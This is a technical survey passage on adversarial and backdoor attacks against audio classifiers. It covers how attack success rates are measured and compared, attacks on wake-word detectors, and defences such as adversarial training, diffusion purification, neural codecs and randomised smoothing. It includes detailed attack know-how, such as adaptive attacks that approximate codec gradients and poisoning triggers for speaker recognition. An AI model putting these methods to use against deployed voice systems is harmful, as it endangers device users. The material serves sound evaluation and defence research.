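Success also differs between targets in real attacks on related systems. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) tests attacks in which someone tampers with the training data so that a hidden sound later makes the system recognise a chosen speaker. With 50 target speakers and the hidden sound as strong as the speech, the paper reports an average success of 65.98 per cent and a range of 50.33 to 93.20 per cent for individual targets.

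The two extra classes in the 12-class task, "silence" and "unknown", further complicate the average. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) lists a typical test set with 408 clips of "silence", 408 of "unknown" and between 396 and 425 of each command. (The printed total is 4,980 clips, but the rows add up to 4,890.) In the training set, "unknown" makes up 63 per cent of the clips, so an average over clips in those proportions would mostly measure how easily the attack changes the prediction for "unknown" clips.

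Leaving out the "silence" class can raise an attack's reported success rate. Vadillo and Santana's best universal perturbations had a mean fooling ratio of 66.4 per cent over all twelve labels, but 70.6 per cent without "silence", because they changed the classifier's prediction for only about a fifth of the "silence" clips.

The "unknown" class also hides some changes. An attack that makes the network confuse "bed" with "tree" causes an error in the 35-word task but not in the 12-class task, where both words are "unknown". Turning "stop" into "unknown" may not prevent the command. Jabbeen and colleagues describe devices that forward the sound to a cloud recogniser when they detect no keyword, and that recogniser may still recognise "stop". An attack that turns "unknown" into "stop", however, makes the device act at once.

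### How certain is a rate from a few hundred clips?

If an attack succeeds on $k$ of $n$ independent clips, the observed rate is $\hat p = k/n$, and an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The best attack by Deng and colleagues transferred to the keyword transformer on 205 of 350 clips, or 58.6 per cent. The standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 53 to 64 per cent. The basic iterative attack succeeded on 176 of the 350 clips, which gives an interval of about 45 to 56 per cent.

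The intervals overlap slightly, but that does not settle whether one attack is better, because both used the same clips. The right comparison uses only the clips on which one attack succeeded and the other failed. If the better attack alone succeeded on $b$ clips and the weaker one alone on $c$ clips, researchers can compute

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and treat values above 1.96 as statistically significant. Here $b - c$ is 29. If $b$ is 59 and $c$ is 30, $z$ is 3.1, which is clear evidence of a difference. If they are 130 and 101, $z$ is 1.9, which is not quite enough. The two success rates are the same in both cases, so a paper also needs to publish the results clip by clip, or at least $b$ and $c$.

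The simple interval fails near 0 and 100 per cent. Deng and colleagues' attack changed every clip on BC-ResNet, the network for which they built it, and the formula would give 100 ± 0 per cent. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval for a success rate runs from 98.9 to 100 per cent when all 350 of 350 attempts succeed. One cell of a source-to-target table typically covers 50 attempts. If 40 of them succeed, the interval runs from 67 to 89 per cent, so small differences between cells mean little.

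Both formulas assume independent attempts. Alzantot and colleagues made 4,500 attempts on only 500 clips, and a clip that resists one target word may resist others. Treating all attempts as independent gives their 87 per cent success rate a margin of error of 1 point, while treating each clip as a single observation gives 3 points. The right margin is probably in between. Neither margin includes the variation from retraining the same network.

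### Success against the size of the perturbation

Bhattacharya and colleagues found that projected gradient descent produced the chosen word in 12.63 per cent of attempts, while Xie and colleagues reported 96.03 per cent for the same method. The two studies used different networks and different attack settings. Bhattacharya and colleagues allowed each sample to change by at most 0.01 and took ten steps, each as large as that limit. Xie and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.03. When they restricted the attack to 0.065 seconds, about enough time for one step, its success fell to 11.96 per cent.

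A single success rate depends on the attacker's budget and effort as well as the network's weakness. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticises researchers for comparing attacks by incompatible criteria, such as success at a fixed budget in one paper and the median perturbation size in another. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plots success against the budget and against the number of steps or queries.

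A researcher can plot the curve of robust accuracy by running the attack once for each budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests searching instead for the smallest successful budget for each input, which takes less computation. Suppose a network misclassifies one of ten clips from the start, and the faintest successful perturbations for the other nine have SNRs of 60, 55, 50, 48, 44, 40, 38, 30 and 22 dB. With a minimum SNR of 45 dB, the attack flips four clips, and robust accuracy is 50 per cent. A minimum of 35 dB allows louder perturbations, so the attack flips seven and robust accuracy falls to 20 per cent. At 20 dB, it flips all nine, and robust accuracy is zero.

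Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) show in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers* that a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) corresponds to an L2 budget for the perturbation. As in Kereliuk and colleagues' attack on music, each clip's budget is proportional to the L2 norm of the original. At 45 dB, a one-second recording with a power of 0.01 has a budget of 0.071, and one with a hundredth of that power has 0.0071. Plotting attack success against a fixed L2 norm would mean using the same budget for both recordings, which would probably make the quiet one look easier to attack.

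In *Adversarial Robustness in Speech Commands*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Illinois, Hwang (2023) attacked a keyword spotter at fixed signal-to-noise ratios. At 45 dB, accuracy fell to 64.4 per cent under the one-step fast gradient sign method and to 21.0 per cent under projected gradient descent with 45 steps. The perturbations were the same size, so the difference comes from how each method searches for them. Testing with only the one-step method would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

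Hwang also reports drops in accuracy of 29.1 per cent for the one-step method and 62 per cent for the iterative one. If these are percentage points, adding them to the remaining accuracies gives clean accuracies of 93.5 and 83 per cent, so the figures cannot all describe the same network on the same clips. With either clean accuracy, the iterative attack caused the network to misclassify about three quarters of the clips it had classified correctly.

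Attack success also needs to be compared with the effect of random noise of the same size. In Subramanian and colleagues' tests, white noise at 20 dB changed about a fifth of the labels. At 45 dB, noise would have less than 1/300 of that power and would probably change very few labels, so it is unlikely to explain Hwang's results.

*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) compares random noise, background babble, a competing talker and adversarial perturbations at the same SNRs, from 0 to 40 dB in steps of 10, on speech models that learn from unlabelled recordings. Targeted attacks also need to be compared with non-adversarial noise. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) confirms that unoptimised noise does not make an audio language model recognise the attacker's chosen phrases. A keyword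 spotter is more likely to output the attacker's target by chance. If noise makes its output random among twelve answers, it gives any particular word about 8 per cent of the time.

The closest recent counterpart to Hwang's experiment is *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, which Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026. They multiplied each mel band of the spectrogram by a factor that stayed constant throughout the recording, much as a different microphone would. With a budget of 0.1, every factor lies between 0.9 and 1.1. They plotted accuracy on the 35 words of Speech Commands for budgets from 0 to 1 and compared projected gradient descent with a random search within the same budget. They trained five copies of each of two network designs and plotted 95 per cent confidence intervals around the mean. Gradient descent beat random search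 on Speech Commands by a statistically significant margin with both designs.

At a budget of 1, the end of Dettmer and colleagues' curve, the attacker can set every factor to zero and erase all differences between recordings. The network would then give the same answer every time and be right on only about one word in 35, but neither search found this filter reliably. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the curve until the attack succeeds every time. As with Kereliuk and colleagues' attack on music, failures when the budget sets no real limit suggest a weak search, so Dettmer and colleagues' accuracies at large budgets overestimate robustness. Their budget is the size of the factors, not the SNR, so comparing their curve with Hwang's results would require further measurements.

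Bhattacharya and colleagues report neither such a curve nor an SNR for their codec attack. They limit the changes to the codec's numbers, which does not fix the size of the change to the sound. They also don't report the network's accuracy on unaltered clips that have passed through the codec. The attack's high success may partly reflect a larger perturbation than the competing methods had, or damage from the codec itself.

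### Wake-word detectors

A wake-word detector has to make a decision many times a second, and most of the time the right decision is to do nothing. Its designers choose a threshold $\eta$ and often average the probability of the wake word over the last $W$ windows, so that the device wakes only if

$$s_t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=t-W+1}^{t} p_j \ge \eta.$$

Suppose someone says "Alexa", and six successive windows give probabilities of 0.30, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. Averaged over $W = 4$ windows, the probability peaks at 0.925, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the device wakes. An attacker who lowers the third probability to 0.05 changes the network's classification of that window, but the highest average is 0.70, so the device still wakes. Lowering the fourth to 0.05 as well reduces the highest average to 0.475, and the device does not wake.

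An attacker trying to wake the device without the word faces a similar problem. If four windows of background sound each have a probability of 0.02, raising one to 0.99 brings the average to only 0.26. The attacker has to raise three. Neighbouring windows contain mostly the same sound, so one perturbation may affect several of them, but it appears at a different position in each. The success rate on single clips does not measure how often one perturbation raises enough windows.

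For the device as a whole, engineers report two kinds of error:

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{missed wake words}}{\text{spoken wake words}}, \qquad \text{false acceptances per hour} = \frac{\text{activations without the wake word}}{\text{hours of sound without it}}.$$

Lowering the detection threshold reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances, so either figure alone is easy to improve. *Generating Adversarial Samples For Training Wake-up Word Detection Systems Against Confusing Words* (2022) compares detectors by their false rejection rates at one false acceptance per hour. For recordings that include words similar to the wake word, it allows twenty per hour, and the baseline detector still rejects 68.60 per cent of the wake words. The same detector performs well at the stricter limit on recordings without similar words. The "adversarial samples" in the title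 are synthetic training recordings, not small perturbations of existing ones. The number of false acceptances evidently depends as much on the test recordings as on the threshold.

An experimenter measuring an attack should set the detection threshold using ordinary sound and keep it fixed. In the test by Li and colleagues, the real Alexa's false rejection rate rose from 8 to 90 per cent while the adversarial music played. They counted the device's responses, so the result reflects whatever threshold and averaging Amazon used.

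Measuring the rate of false acceptances requires long recordings. If a detector makes none in $h$ hours, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about $3/h$ per hour. Warden's baseline made none during the speech-free parts of a ten-minute stream, but even ten full minutes without one would be compatible with a rate of 18 an hour. For attacks that try to wake a device, experimenters should count the hours of adversarial sound separately, because ordinary television doesn't test how the detector responds to such sound.

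### What to report

Readers can compare two success rates only if both papers state:

- the dataset version, the possible labels and the number of clips, including those of "unknown" and "silence"
- the clean accuracy on the same clips, and whether the rate includes clips that the network already misclassified
- whether the attack was targeted, how the researchers chose the target words, and the results for the hardest and easiest pairs
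- the attacker's access to the network and the number of steps or queries
- the results at several budgets or SNRs, with random noise of the same sizes for comparison
- a confidence interval, with the number of separate clips and trained networks behind it
- for a wake-word detector, the threshold, the averaging, and both kinds of error with and without the attack

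## 2015–2026: defences and how far they hold

Manufacturers can train a network on adversarial examples, clean each recording before the network receives it, or change the front end. Published results for these defences range from almost no benefit to nearly complete recovery, partly because some experimenters gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and others gave none.

### Training on adversarial examples

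Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training reduces the loss on recordings as they are, while adversarial training reduces the loss that remains after an attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(S,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(S+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

For each batch of recordings, the program holds the parameters $\theta$ fixed and runs an attack, such as projected gradient descent, to find a harmful perturbation $\delta$ for every recording. It then holds the perturbations fixed and updates $\theta$ on the altered recordings with their correct labels. If the attack has turned a "yes" into "no", the update pushes the network back towards "yes". The next attack runs against the updated network. A ten-step attack makes training take about eleven times as much computation,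 so many researchers use only one step.

In 2015, Kereliuk and colleagues tried a one-step version of adversarial training on their music classifiers. For each piece, they picked a random genre, moved the spectrogram one gradient step towards it and trained the network to give the correct genre anyway. They then attacked the retrained networks with the same iterative adversary as before, with practically no limit on the perturbation.

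| Network (Latin Music Database) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
| Fully connected, retrained | 0.55 | 0.06 | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional, retrained | 0.56 | 0.21 | 9.7 dB |

Because the perturbation had no real limit, the SNR is more informative than the accuracy under attack. Retraining hardly changed the SNR, whereas an effective defence would have forced the attacker to use louder perturbations. It also reduced both networks' accuracy on clean music. Kereliuk and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples lie so densely around each recording that training on a few of them does not protect against the rest. The attack they used in training was also much weaker than the one they used in testing. It took one step instead of up to 100, and it skipped the Griffin-Lim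 pass, so many of the training spectrograms probably did not correspond to any sound.

Ten years later, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, obtained a clearer benefit with log-mel spectrograms of birdsong. They kept the loss on the clean spectrogram and added a penalty for any difference between the network's answers to the clean and the altered version:

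$$L\big(f_\theta(S),\,y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,L\big(f_\theta(S+\delta),\,f_\theta(S)\big).$$

A small $\lambda$ puts more weight on consistent answers. During training, the program also shifted the network's parameters slightly in a harmful direction so that the result would not depend on their exact values. The inner attack took a single step with a budget of 0.1 per cell.

Training this way improved performance on clean recordings. Averaged over seven test sets, the mean precision score rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for a convolutional network and to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, which compares each recording with learned example sounds. The training recordings were mostly of single birds close to the microphone, while the test recordings came from stationary sensors that picked up wind and several species at once. The gains tended to be larger where the two differed more. Training and test clips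 in Speech Commands come from the same collection, so a keyword spotter might gain less on the standard test.

Resistance to attacks improved much less. Heinrich and colleagues ran two attacks, each with ten steps of projected gradient descent. One was designed to maximise the classification loss, and the other to change the network's internal representation of the sound as much as possible. The scores below are for AudioProtoPNet. A score of 1 means the attack did no harm, and a score near 0 means it destroyed the network's performance.

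| Budget per cell | Loss attack, ordinary training | Loss attack, adversarial training | Representation attack, ordinary training | Representation attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The network was trained on one-step perturbations of size 0.1, but a ten-step attack with a budget of only 0.05 reduced its score to zero. One-step training evidently did not prepare it for an attacker who recomputes the gradient at each step. Its score of 0.56 against another attack with the same 0.05 budget is not evidence of robustness, because robustness has to be judged against the strongest known attack.

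### Adding noise and rebuilding the sound

Cleaning a recording before classification requires no new network. If $C$ is the cleaning step, the device computes $f(C(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. An attacker who doesn't know about $C$ computes the perturbation on $f$ alone, and the cleaning may remove it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about $C$ and optimises the perturbation $\delta$ for $f(C(x+\delta))$.

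Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022), in *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, converted speech to a mel spectrogram, added random noise to its cells (a step they called mel domain noise flooding) and used a neural network to turn the result back into sound. The mel bands keep the broad shape of the speech but discard detail that can carry a perturbation, and the noise is meant to mask any perturbation that remains.

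They tested it on DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser, with 500 audiobook recordings. The rebuilt sound had audible artefacts, so they first retrained the recogniser on a mixture of rebuilt and original speech. The attacker had full access to the model and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent, aiming for any wrong transcription. The table gives word error rates, which can exceed 100 per cent because extra words also count as errors.

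| Defence | No attack | L2 budget of 1.5 | L-infinity budget of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 87.9% | 115.4% |
| Noise added to the samples | 15.7% | 70.6% | 93.3% |
| Rebuilding with MelGAN | 14.8% | 84.2% | 104.0% |
| Noise flooding, then MelGAN | 16.0% | 52.4% | 65.6% |

Rebuilding alone did little. Noise flooding did much more, but the recogniser still got about half the words wrong, too many for it to be of much use. Random noise also makes the attacker's gradient vary from one calculation to the next. When Mehlman and colleagues let the attacker average the gradient over five random draws, the share of words the recogniser got wrong rose from 52.4 to 63.3 per cent, which removed nearly a third of the improvement. They did not report results for averages over more draws.

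Their lowest error rate under the L2 attack, 39.2 per cent, came from another rebuilding network, WaveGAN, without noise flooding. They point out that WaveGAN itself uses random numbers, which gives the attacker slightly different gradients each time. However, they report the harder averaging attack only for MelGAN with noise flooding, so they do not show whether WaveGAN's lower error rate holds against it.

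The result also depends on whether the defender expects the right attack. Mehlman and colleagues added more noise to the mel bands where earlier L2 perturbations had been strongest. Compared with equal noise in every band, this lowered the error rate from 64.0 to 52.4 per cent against the L2 attack but raised it from 25.8 to 65.6 per cent against the L-infinity attack. An attacker who knows how the noise is distributed can choose the perturbation accordingly.

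Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied a related idea to spoken commands in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. Their defence, AudioPure, adds a limited amount of noise to the recording,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\;x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal N(0, I),$$

and lets a diffusion model remove it step by step. The factor $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps $t$ increases. With too little noise the perturbation survives, and with too much the model may turn a "yes" into another word. Wu and colleagues report up to 20 per cent higher robust accuracy than earlier defences, including in tests with attacks adapted to the purification. An attacker can compute gradients through a diffusion model, as the attack on speech enhancement described earlier did, but the many steps make this expensive.

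### Codecs and blocked gradients

A neural audio codec compresses a recording by turning the sound into lists of numbers and replacing each list with the nearest entry from a fixed codebook. A second codebook approximates the remaining error, a third approximates the error left after that, and so on.

Suppose the codebooks contain single numbers instead of lists, with 0 and 1 in the first and −0.2, 0 and 0.2 in the second. The value 0.83 becomes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A perturbation that raises it to 0.84 leaves the result at 0.8. But raising 0.89 to 0.91 changes the result from 0.8 to 1.0, a change ten times as large as the perturbation. The codec therefore erases most small perturbations and enlarges the few that cross a boundary between codebook entries. The gradient is zero everywhere except at these boundaries, so ordinary gradient descent cannot find them.

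Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, studied how this affects an evaluation. They placed three codecs before the small "base" version of Whisper and, separately, wav2vec 2.0. They used attacks designed to cause any wrong transcription while changing each sample by at most $\varepsilon$.

The first attacker didn't know about the codec. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 recordings, the attack raised undefended Whisper's word error rate from 5.25 to 38.46 per cent. Random noise of the same size left the error rate at 5.21 per cent, so the damage came from the direction of the perturbation. The codecs reduced the error rate under attack to between 8.94 and 11.07 per cent, compared with about 19 per cent for the conventional formats MP3 and Opus. On wav2vec 2.0, MP3 and Opus did more harm than the attack, as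 the error rate was 10.06 per cent without a defence and about 17 per cent with either format.

An intermediate number of codebooks often worked best under this attack. With few codebooks, the codec damaged the speech, and with many it preserved more of the perturbation.

Prescott and colleagues then used a common adaptive attack that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published in 2018. It runs the real codec to compute the loss, but computes the gradient as if the codec returned its input unchanged. It also averages over eight slightly noisy copies of the recording. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, Whisper's error rate with the three codecs in place was only about 7 per cent. The informed attacker had five times the earlier budget, yet did less damage than the uninformed one. An informed attacker could always have used the uninformed attacker's perturbation, so the low error rate pointed to a failed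 search, as did the attack's loss, which had barely changed.

The third attack replaced each choice from a codebook with a weighted average of its entries. For a value $r$ and entries $e_1, \dots, e_M$, the weights are

$$w_j = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert r-e_j\rVert_2^2/\tau\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\left(-\lVert r-e_l\rVert_2^2/\tau\right)}.$$

With entries of 0 and 1, the real codec turns both 0.30 and 0.35 into 0. At $\tau = 1$, the weighted average turns them into 0.40 and 0.43, so the attacker can see that a larger value moves the output towards 1. The attacker lowers $\tau$ to 0.1 during the attack, which brings the average close to the real codec's choice. Prescott and colleagues used this approximation only to search for perturbations and tested them on the real codec.

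This attack generally did the most damage, especially with few or an intermediate number of codebooks, and the apparent best setting largely disappeared. The results may still understate the danger, because the researchers used one schedule for $\tau$ instead of tuning it for each codec. The error rates are for sentence transcription and do not carry over to keywords. Bhattacharya and colleagues' attack on spoken commands also casts doubt on codecs as a defence, because its perturbations had already passed through a codec's decoder and still worked.

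An attack adapted to a defence therefore has to include every step between the microphone and the decision. The attacker needs to replace steps that round or select with approximations that have useful gradients, and to average over many draws when a step is random. The attacker must then test the perturbation on the real defence. Comparing the result with that of a simpler attack, as Prescott and colleagues did, can reveal that the search for a perturbation has failed.

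### Recovering the original word with a second attack

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* recovers the original label by attacking the adversarial example again. Most attacks look for a small perturbation, so they stop soon after the label changes. For example, a classifier might give an altered recording of "yes" a logit of 3.1 for "no", 3.0 for "yes" and less than 1 for every other word. The defender doesn't know the original word, but can change the recording to make "no" less likely. Once the logit for "no" falls below the logit for "yes", the classifier labels the recording "yes" again.

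In symbols, if $x+\delta$ lies just beyond the boundary between the two words, undoing a tiny share $\mu$ of the perturbation is enough:

$$C\big(x+(1-\mu)\,\delta\big) = C(x).$$

The defender does not know $\delta$, but the gradient for the wrong word often points in roughly the opposite direction. The second attack continues until the label changes.

The researchers tested this on BC-ResNet-8, using 1,000 successfully attacked Speech Commands clips for each of five attacks. They ran the second attack with three different methods, and the table gives the lowest and highest share of clips for which it recovered the original word.

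| First attack | Original word recovered |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 97.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.7 to 99.8% |
| DeepFool | 99.6 to 99.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% |
| JSMA, which changes the most influential cells one after another | 100% |

The recovery rate was lowest for the one-step attack, which does not refine its perturbation. This fits the explanation that the method depends on attacks stopping close to the boundary.

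None of the attackers knew of the defence, and all used a software library's default settings. An adaptive attacker would continue after the label changed, for instance until "no" led by 10 logits, as in Abdoli and colleagues' penalty method. The attacker could also look for a perturbed recording for which the nearest other word is "go" instead of "yes", so that the second attack produces another error. Either change would probably require a louder perturbation, but these results don't show how much louder.

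The paper's tests on photographs suggest that this weakness is real. They used a targeted one-step attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The defence recovered about 96 per cent of the original labels when the target was the class the network ranked second most likely, but only 27 per cent when it was the third and 12 per cent when it was the fifth. Against the basic iterative method, the defence still recovered about 85 per cent for the fifth. The one-step attack was crude and wasn't designed to defeat the defence, but it succeeded because a large step in a straight line had moved each picture far from its original class.

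The method also needs a separate detector, because if the second attack runs on an unaltered "yes" that the network classified correctly, it continues until the answer is wrong. In the CIFAR-10 tests, one detector caught 95.3 per cent of the attacked pictures but also flagged 14.3 per cent of the clean ones. Another flagged only 3.6 per cent of the clean pictures but missed more than a fifth of the attacked ones. The researchers did not test a detector on speech. Almost all the sound a kitchen device receives is unaltered, so even a low rate of false alarms could cause more errors than attackers do.

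### Changing the front end

Some front ends may make a classifier harder to attack. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022), in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, trained the same convolutional network, ResNet-18, on ordinary spectrograms, MFCCs and wavelet spectrograms, which use short wave patterns instead of the Fourier transform. All three were made from the same recordings of everyday sounds, such as sirens and barking dogs. The researchers varied the settings of each front end and ran six attacks on the resulting inputs.

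The wavelet version had the highest average accuracy and took relatively many gradient calculations to attack. Attacks transferred between networks least often with MFCCs. Across the models, higher accuracy generally went with a higher fooling rate.

Making an attack take more work slows an attacker down but doesn't stop the attack, and someone who prepares one universal perturbation does that work only once. The attacks also changed the spectrograms directly. Esmaeilpour and colleagues argue that spectrograms and recordings can be converted into each other, but many edited spectrograms match no recording. To compare front ends for real devices, researchers would have to attack the audio samples through each one, with the same limit on how much the sound can change.

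In *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021) took a wake-word detector modelled on Amazon's and added a model of the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. This model filters the spectrogram for patterns that change at particular speeds in time and frequency. The attackers had full access to the detector both with and without it. At the same level of distortion, universal perturbations were always less effective against the version with cortical features. This is better evidence than a test with an uninformed attacker, but it applies only to universal perturbations, which are harder to build than ones fitted to a single recording.

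### Guarantees

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the classifier's output, whatever the attacker knows.

The usual method for large networks is randomised smoothing, from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every sample, runs the network many times with new noise and takes the most frequent answer. Suppose the network answers "yes" with a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Then the most frequent answer remains "yes" for every perturbation with

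$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof rests on the overlap between the noisy versions of two similar recordings. If the perturbation is small compared with the noise, most noisy versions of the altered "yes" could equally have come from the original. At $p = 0.9$, a perturbation of norm $\sigma$ can lower the probability of "yes" to 0.61 at worst, and one of $1.28\,\sigma$ to 0.5.

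For a one-second recording with a power of 0.01, noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ gives an SNR of 20 dB. The guarantee then covers the following perturbations.

| Probability of "yes" under noise | Largest L2 norm covered | SNR of such a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.013 | 60 dB |
| 0.99 | 0.023 | 55 dB |
| 0.999 | 0.031 | 52 dB |

None of these reaches the 45 dB (a norm of 0.071) at which Hwang attacked a keyword spotter. To cover that at $p = 0.99$, the defender would have to add noise at about 10 dB, and the network would have to recognise the word in 99 per cent of the noisy copies.

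The defender also has to estimate $p$. If five runs all give "yes", the defender can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that $p$ is above 0.55, which guarantees the answer against perturbations with a norm of up to $0.12\,\sigma$. A thousand unanimous runs raise that limit to about $2.7\,\sigma$, but a battery-powered device cannot run its network a thousand times for every word. Mehlman and colleagues used randomised smoothing with five runs as their comparison defence, listed in the table above as "noise added to the samples". They averaged character probabilities instead of counting answers, and they measured error rates without certifying robustness.

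For speech commands, Wu and colleagues combined randomised smoothing with AudioPure. AudioPure's diffusion model removes the smoothing noise before classification, which can raise $p$ and so extend the guarantee. They report higher certified accuracy than the defences they compared it with. Certified accuracy is the share of clips that have both a correct answer and a guarantee for the stated budget. The certificates cover changes with a small L2 norm, but playing the same "yes" a few milliseconds later or through a different microphone can change the samples by far more, even though a listener would hardly notice.

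## 2014–2026: why the change can be spread over time and frequency

Most of the attacks described so far slightly change nearly every sample or cell of a recording, including the pauses around the word. A listener needs only a few sounds to recognise "yes", but changes everywhere else can still help an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation in 2014, in the paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method. They argued that deep networks behave too much like simple weighted sums, in which thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one. Other researchers had suspected that adversarial examples came from the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

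### Thousands of small changes

Suppose that a keyword spotter computes the lead of "yes" over "left" as a weighted sum of the 3,920 cells in the log-mel spectrogram:

$$s = b + \sum_{i=1}^{3920} w_i S_i.$$

The weights $w_i$ are the gradient of this lead, so the sign step moves every cell by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces it. With $n$ cells and weights of average size $m$, the lead falls by

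$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n.$$

In the earlier example, "yes" led "left" by 4. With an average weight of 0.01, changing each of the 3,920 cells by 0.1 reduces that lead by 0.1 × 0.01 × 3,920 = 3.92, to 0.08. A change of 0.103 per cell would make the answer "left", and the energy in each cell would change by only about a tenth. To get the same 3.92 from one average cell, the attacker would have to change it by 392, which means multiplying or dividing its energy by a number with 171 digits.

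The perturbation's effect grows with the number of spectrogram cells, even when the largest change to any one cell stays the same. But a network trained on a finer grid may learn smaller weights, so higher resolution does not by itself make the network easier to attack.

Random noise of the same size does far less, because about half of its changes counteract the other half. With random signs, the 3,920 changes of 0.1 typically move the lead by 0.1 × 0.01 × √3,920 = 0.06. For the same reason, training on noisy inputs gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise added to every pixel, and it misclassified 86.2 per cent of the images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Training on adversarial examples reduced the figure to 17.9 per cent.

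A logistic regression that separates threes from sevens really is a weighted sum, so the sign step is exactly the worst possible perturbation within an L-infinity budget. In a test, this step raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by 0.25. Adversarial examples therefore do not require a deep or strongly nonlinear network. The test does not prove that deep networks fail for the same reason, but *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which proposed a different explanation, described the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time.

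### The budget sets the shape

The six-cell example showed that the sign step is the best perturbation only under an L-infinity budget. The table adds an L1 budget.

| Budget | Best perturbation | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | the full $\varepsilon$ in every cell | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ |
| L2 | changes in proportion to the weights | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ |
| L1 | all of $\varepsilon$ in the cell with the largest weight | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_\infty$ |

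The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the one-step attack for the L2 budget separately, under the name "Fast Gradient L2".

To see how much the choice matters, suppose 20 of the 3,920 cells have a weight of 0.4 and the other 3,900 have a weight of 0.008, so the average is still 0.01. The next table gives the smallest-norm perturbation that moves the score by 3.92.

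| Norm to keep small | Change in each of the 20 cells | Change in each of the other 3,900 | Share of the effect from the 20 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% |
| L2 | 0.45 | 0.009 | 93% |
| L1 | 9.8 in one cell, 0 in the rest | 0 | up to 100%, from one cell |

The evenly spread perturbation has an L2 norm of 6.26, about three times the 2.11 an attacker needs when minimizing the L2 norm. The L1 solution multiplies or divides the energy of one cell by about 18,000. An attack under an L-infinity budget therefore perturbs the whole grid even if the network's output depends mainly on 20 cells, so a picture of the perturbation shows little about which cells the output depends on.

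Many audio attacks apply the L-infinity limit to audio samples rather than spectrogram cells. The attacker then has no reason to leave any sample unchanged. Because windows overlap and each covers all frequencies, the changes reach most of the spectrogram. Limits based on hearing steer the changes away from quiet cells, although those cells are the most sensitive.

### Where the weighted sum fails

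Neural networks contain many units that switch on and off. A common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is 0.3 and a perturbation lowers it by 1, the output falls by 0.3, whereas extrapolating from the gradient at the starting point gives a fall of 1.

A network of such units is piecewise linear, and its gradient changes whenever a unit switches. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every such switch on the straight line between two inputs. The paper applies it to image classifiers, on the line from each original image to a misclassified version produced by the fast gradient sign method.

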